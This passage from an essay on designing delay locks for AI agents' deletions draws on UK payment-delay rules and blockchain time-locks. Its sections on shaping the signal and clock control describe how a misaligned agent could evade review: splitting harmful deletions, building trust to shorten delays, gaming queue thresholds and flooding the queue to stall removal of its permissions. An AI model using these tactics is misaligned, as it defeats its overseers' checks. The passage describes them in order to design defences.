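Staffing and backlog affect every action in the queue, but a lock can also vary the delay according to each action's risk. British banks have had this option for payments since 30 October 2024. *FG24/6* (2024), guidance from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, explains that the rule allowing this is a response to fraud in which criminals trick people into authorising payments. The sender has already approved the payment, so asking for approval again may not help.

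Banks normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Under the new rule, a bank can take longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by somebody other than the payer. The bank must form this suspicion by the end of the first day after the order, according to Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024). It can then hold the payment for up to three more days, but no longer than it needs to decide whether to send it. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) adds that the bank must need the extra time to question the customer or somebody else with relevant information.

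Summaries of the rule give the limit in different units, which shows why a lock should count working time. CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)* gives the extra time as 72 hours, while Foot Anstey's *HM Treasury publishes final draft of payment delay legislation* (2024) gives the whole period as four business days from receipt. For an order received on a Wednesday, 72 hours from the end of Thursday would run out on Sunday night, while four business days would last until Tuesday, giving investigators two more working days.

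The rule also discourages banks from delaying payments without good reason. Linklaters' *UK plans to slow down payments where fraud is suspected* (2024) explains that, under the draft, the bank would have to tell the customer why the payment was late and what information could get it released, and pay any interest or charges the delay caused. The regulator issued its final guidance within weeks of the rule taking effect, which was too early to measure how much fraud the extra time prevented.

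A risk-based delay helps mainly against flooding, because it lets reviewers concentrate on a few suspicious actions. Suppose a classifier flags 89% of the operations agent's harmful deletions and 15% of its harmless ones, as in the earlier example. Flagged deletions wait for approval, and the rest follow the ordinary lock. On a normal day with 40 legitimate deletions, the classifier would flag six, which the two reviewers could check in half an hour. Checking all 40 would take them more than three hours. However, the classifier would miss 11% of harmful deletions, and those would get no extra time. Like the bank, the company can extend the delay only if it already has a reason to be suspicious.

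### How an agent could shape the signal

An agent that knows how the lock measures risk can make a harmful action look less risky, for example by splitting it into small parts. Suppose the classifier flags a large harmful deletion 89% of the time but each of ten smaller ones only 5% of the time. If its errors are independent, it flags at least one of the ten 40% of the time. If the lock holds only the flagged part, it stops 5% of the damage on average. The lock should therefore score all deletions from the same folder or task together, including recent ones that have already run. If it flags one, it should hold the others too.

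A misaligned agent could also exploit a delay that shortens for agents with a good record. Some companies may want such a rule because it makes honest work faster, but the agent could behave well for weeks and then use the shorter delay for its one harmful deletion. It is safer to start from a minimum of eight staffed hours and let the signal only lengthen the delay. Reviewers then have at least that much time even if the agent manipulates every measurement.

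An agent that can see the threshold for a stricter lock could act just before reaching it, much as investors left money market funds faster when the funds approached the threshold for restrictions. Suppose the company's clock pauses only when more than 150 actions are waiting. The agent can submit 149, of which reviewers will check 96, and a harmful deletion among the 149 will run 48% of the time. If the threshold is 96 or fewer, knowing it doesn't help the agent, because reviewers have time to check everything below it.

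A longer delay should also apply to actions already pending, as Lido's does. Otherwise, an agent that expects a busy Monday could submit its harmful deletion on Sunday evening and keep the shorter delay.

An agent might deliberately trigger a longer delay to block other people's work. During the flood of 480 actions, the clock stopped for four working days, which also held up every other agent's deletions. A misaligned agent could use such a pause to delay a change it didn't want, including one that would remove its own permissions. Steps that only restrict an agent should therefore take effect immediately, however long the queue is.

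The company can limit the remaining damage by pausing each agent's clock separately. Suppose each of its four agents is allowed up to 24 pending actions. If one agent exceeds its limit, the lock pauses only that agent's clock, and the reviewers check the other three agents' actions first. There are at most 72 of these, which the reviewers can check in six hours. The pause then delays only the agent that caused it, much as a flood on the Lightning Network would tie up the attacker's own money.

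Extensions also need a limit. The company might allow two extensions of eight staffed hours each, so that no deletion waits longer than 24 staffed hours without a decision. After that, a named person should have to approve or cancel it. If the deletion ran automatically at the limit, the agent could get it through by waiting, despite any objections. Lido does let pending changes run during its cooldown, but LDO holders have already voted for those changes.

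### Compared with default-hold

The table compares four kinds of default-execute lock with default-hold. It assumes that the two reviewers use all their time, recognise 80% of the harmful actions they check and have no more than a day's work on the Friday. In the fourth row, reviewers check only the flagged actions.

| Rule | Harmful deletion submitted Friday 17:00 | Harmful deletion among 480 in midweek | Earliest time for an honest deletion submitted Friday 16:00 |
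|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour lock | Runs 100% of the time | 84% | Saturday 16:00 |
| Eight staffed hours | 20% | 84% | Monday 16:00 |
| Eight staffed hours, pausing above 96 actions | 20% | 20% | Monday 16:00 |
| 24-hour lock, with flagged actions held for approval | 29% | 29% | Saturday 16:00, unless flagged |
| Default-hold | 20% | 20% | As soon as a reviewer approves it |

An adaptive delay can make it less likely that a deletion goes unchecked, but only default-hold stops an unchecked deletion from running. The clock that counts staffed hours and pauses under congestion looks as safe as default-hold only because the reviewers spend all of their time reviewing. It measures whether they had the opportunity to review an action. If they spend the day on other work, the deletion still runs, whereas under default-hold it would stay in the queue.

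Default-hold is also faster for urgent work if a reviewer is available. A reviewer who gets a request at 16:00 on Friday can approve it ten minutes later, whereas under the staffed-hours clock it waits until Monday. The company could let reviewers release an action early, but colleagues in a hurry would then press them to do so. If no reviewer is available, an urgent deletion waits under both rules, so the company needs someone on call.

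An adaptive default-execute lock is mainly useful because routine work continues when reviewers neglect the queue. This is worth having for actions the company can reverse or compensate for at a known cost. For a deletion without a backup, the staffed-hours clock is much better than the original 24-hour lock but still weaker than default-hold. The company can combine the two by holding irreversible actions until somebody approves them and letting the rest run after eight staffed hours. The agent might then try to influence how its actions are classified, so the lock should itself check whether a backup exists.

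### Who controls the clock

The agent should not control the clock or the information it depends on. The lock can count the items in the queue on its own, but it needs a staffing calendar that the agent can't edit and a classifier that reads the files directly instead of relying on the agent's description. If the agent can book meetings for reviewers or sign in on their behalf, it can affect the count of staffed hours without tampering with the lock.

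Lengthening and shortening the delay should also require different permissions. A reviewer should be able to pause the clock without anyone else's approval, because an unnecessary pause is usually easy to correct. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend that reviewers have the authority to stop an agent, pause its work and withdraw its access to tools. Shortening the delay is more dangerous, so it should require a second person and, as in OpenZeppelin's time-lock, take effect only after the current delay has passed.

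Lido divides these powers similarly. Blockworks' *Lido Token Transparency Filing* reports that committees can pause selected parts of the system for a limited time, while changes to its core parameters need a vote of LDO holders. In OpenZeppelin's voting contract, a successful proposal can change the length of the late-vote extension. An attacker who won one vote could therefore weaken the protection for the next, unless the change had to wait in a time-lock.

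A long pause makes it more important to recheck the backup just before a deletion runs. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend that agents recheck their authority at every privileged step, especially after a delay. If anything relevant has changed, the lock should return the deletion to the reviewers.

The company should also test what happens when the signals fail. Reid and colleagues suggest deliberately introducing faults, such as delayed responses and unavailable services, before an agent system goes into use. If the staffing calendar or the classifier stops responding, the clock should stop too. Legitimate deletions would then stall until somebody repaired the fault, but colleagues would soon complain about the stall, while they might never notice a clock that kept running through a weekend when no reviewers were working.
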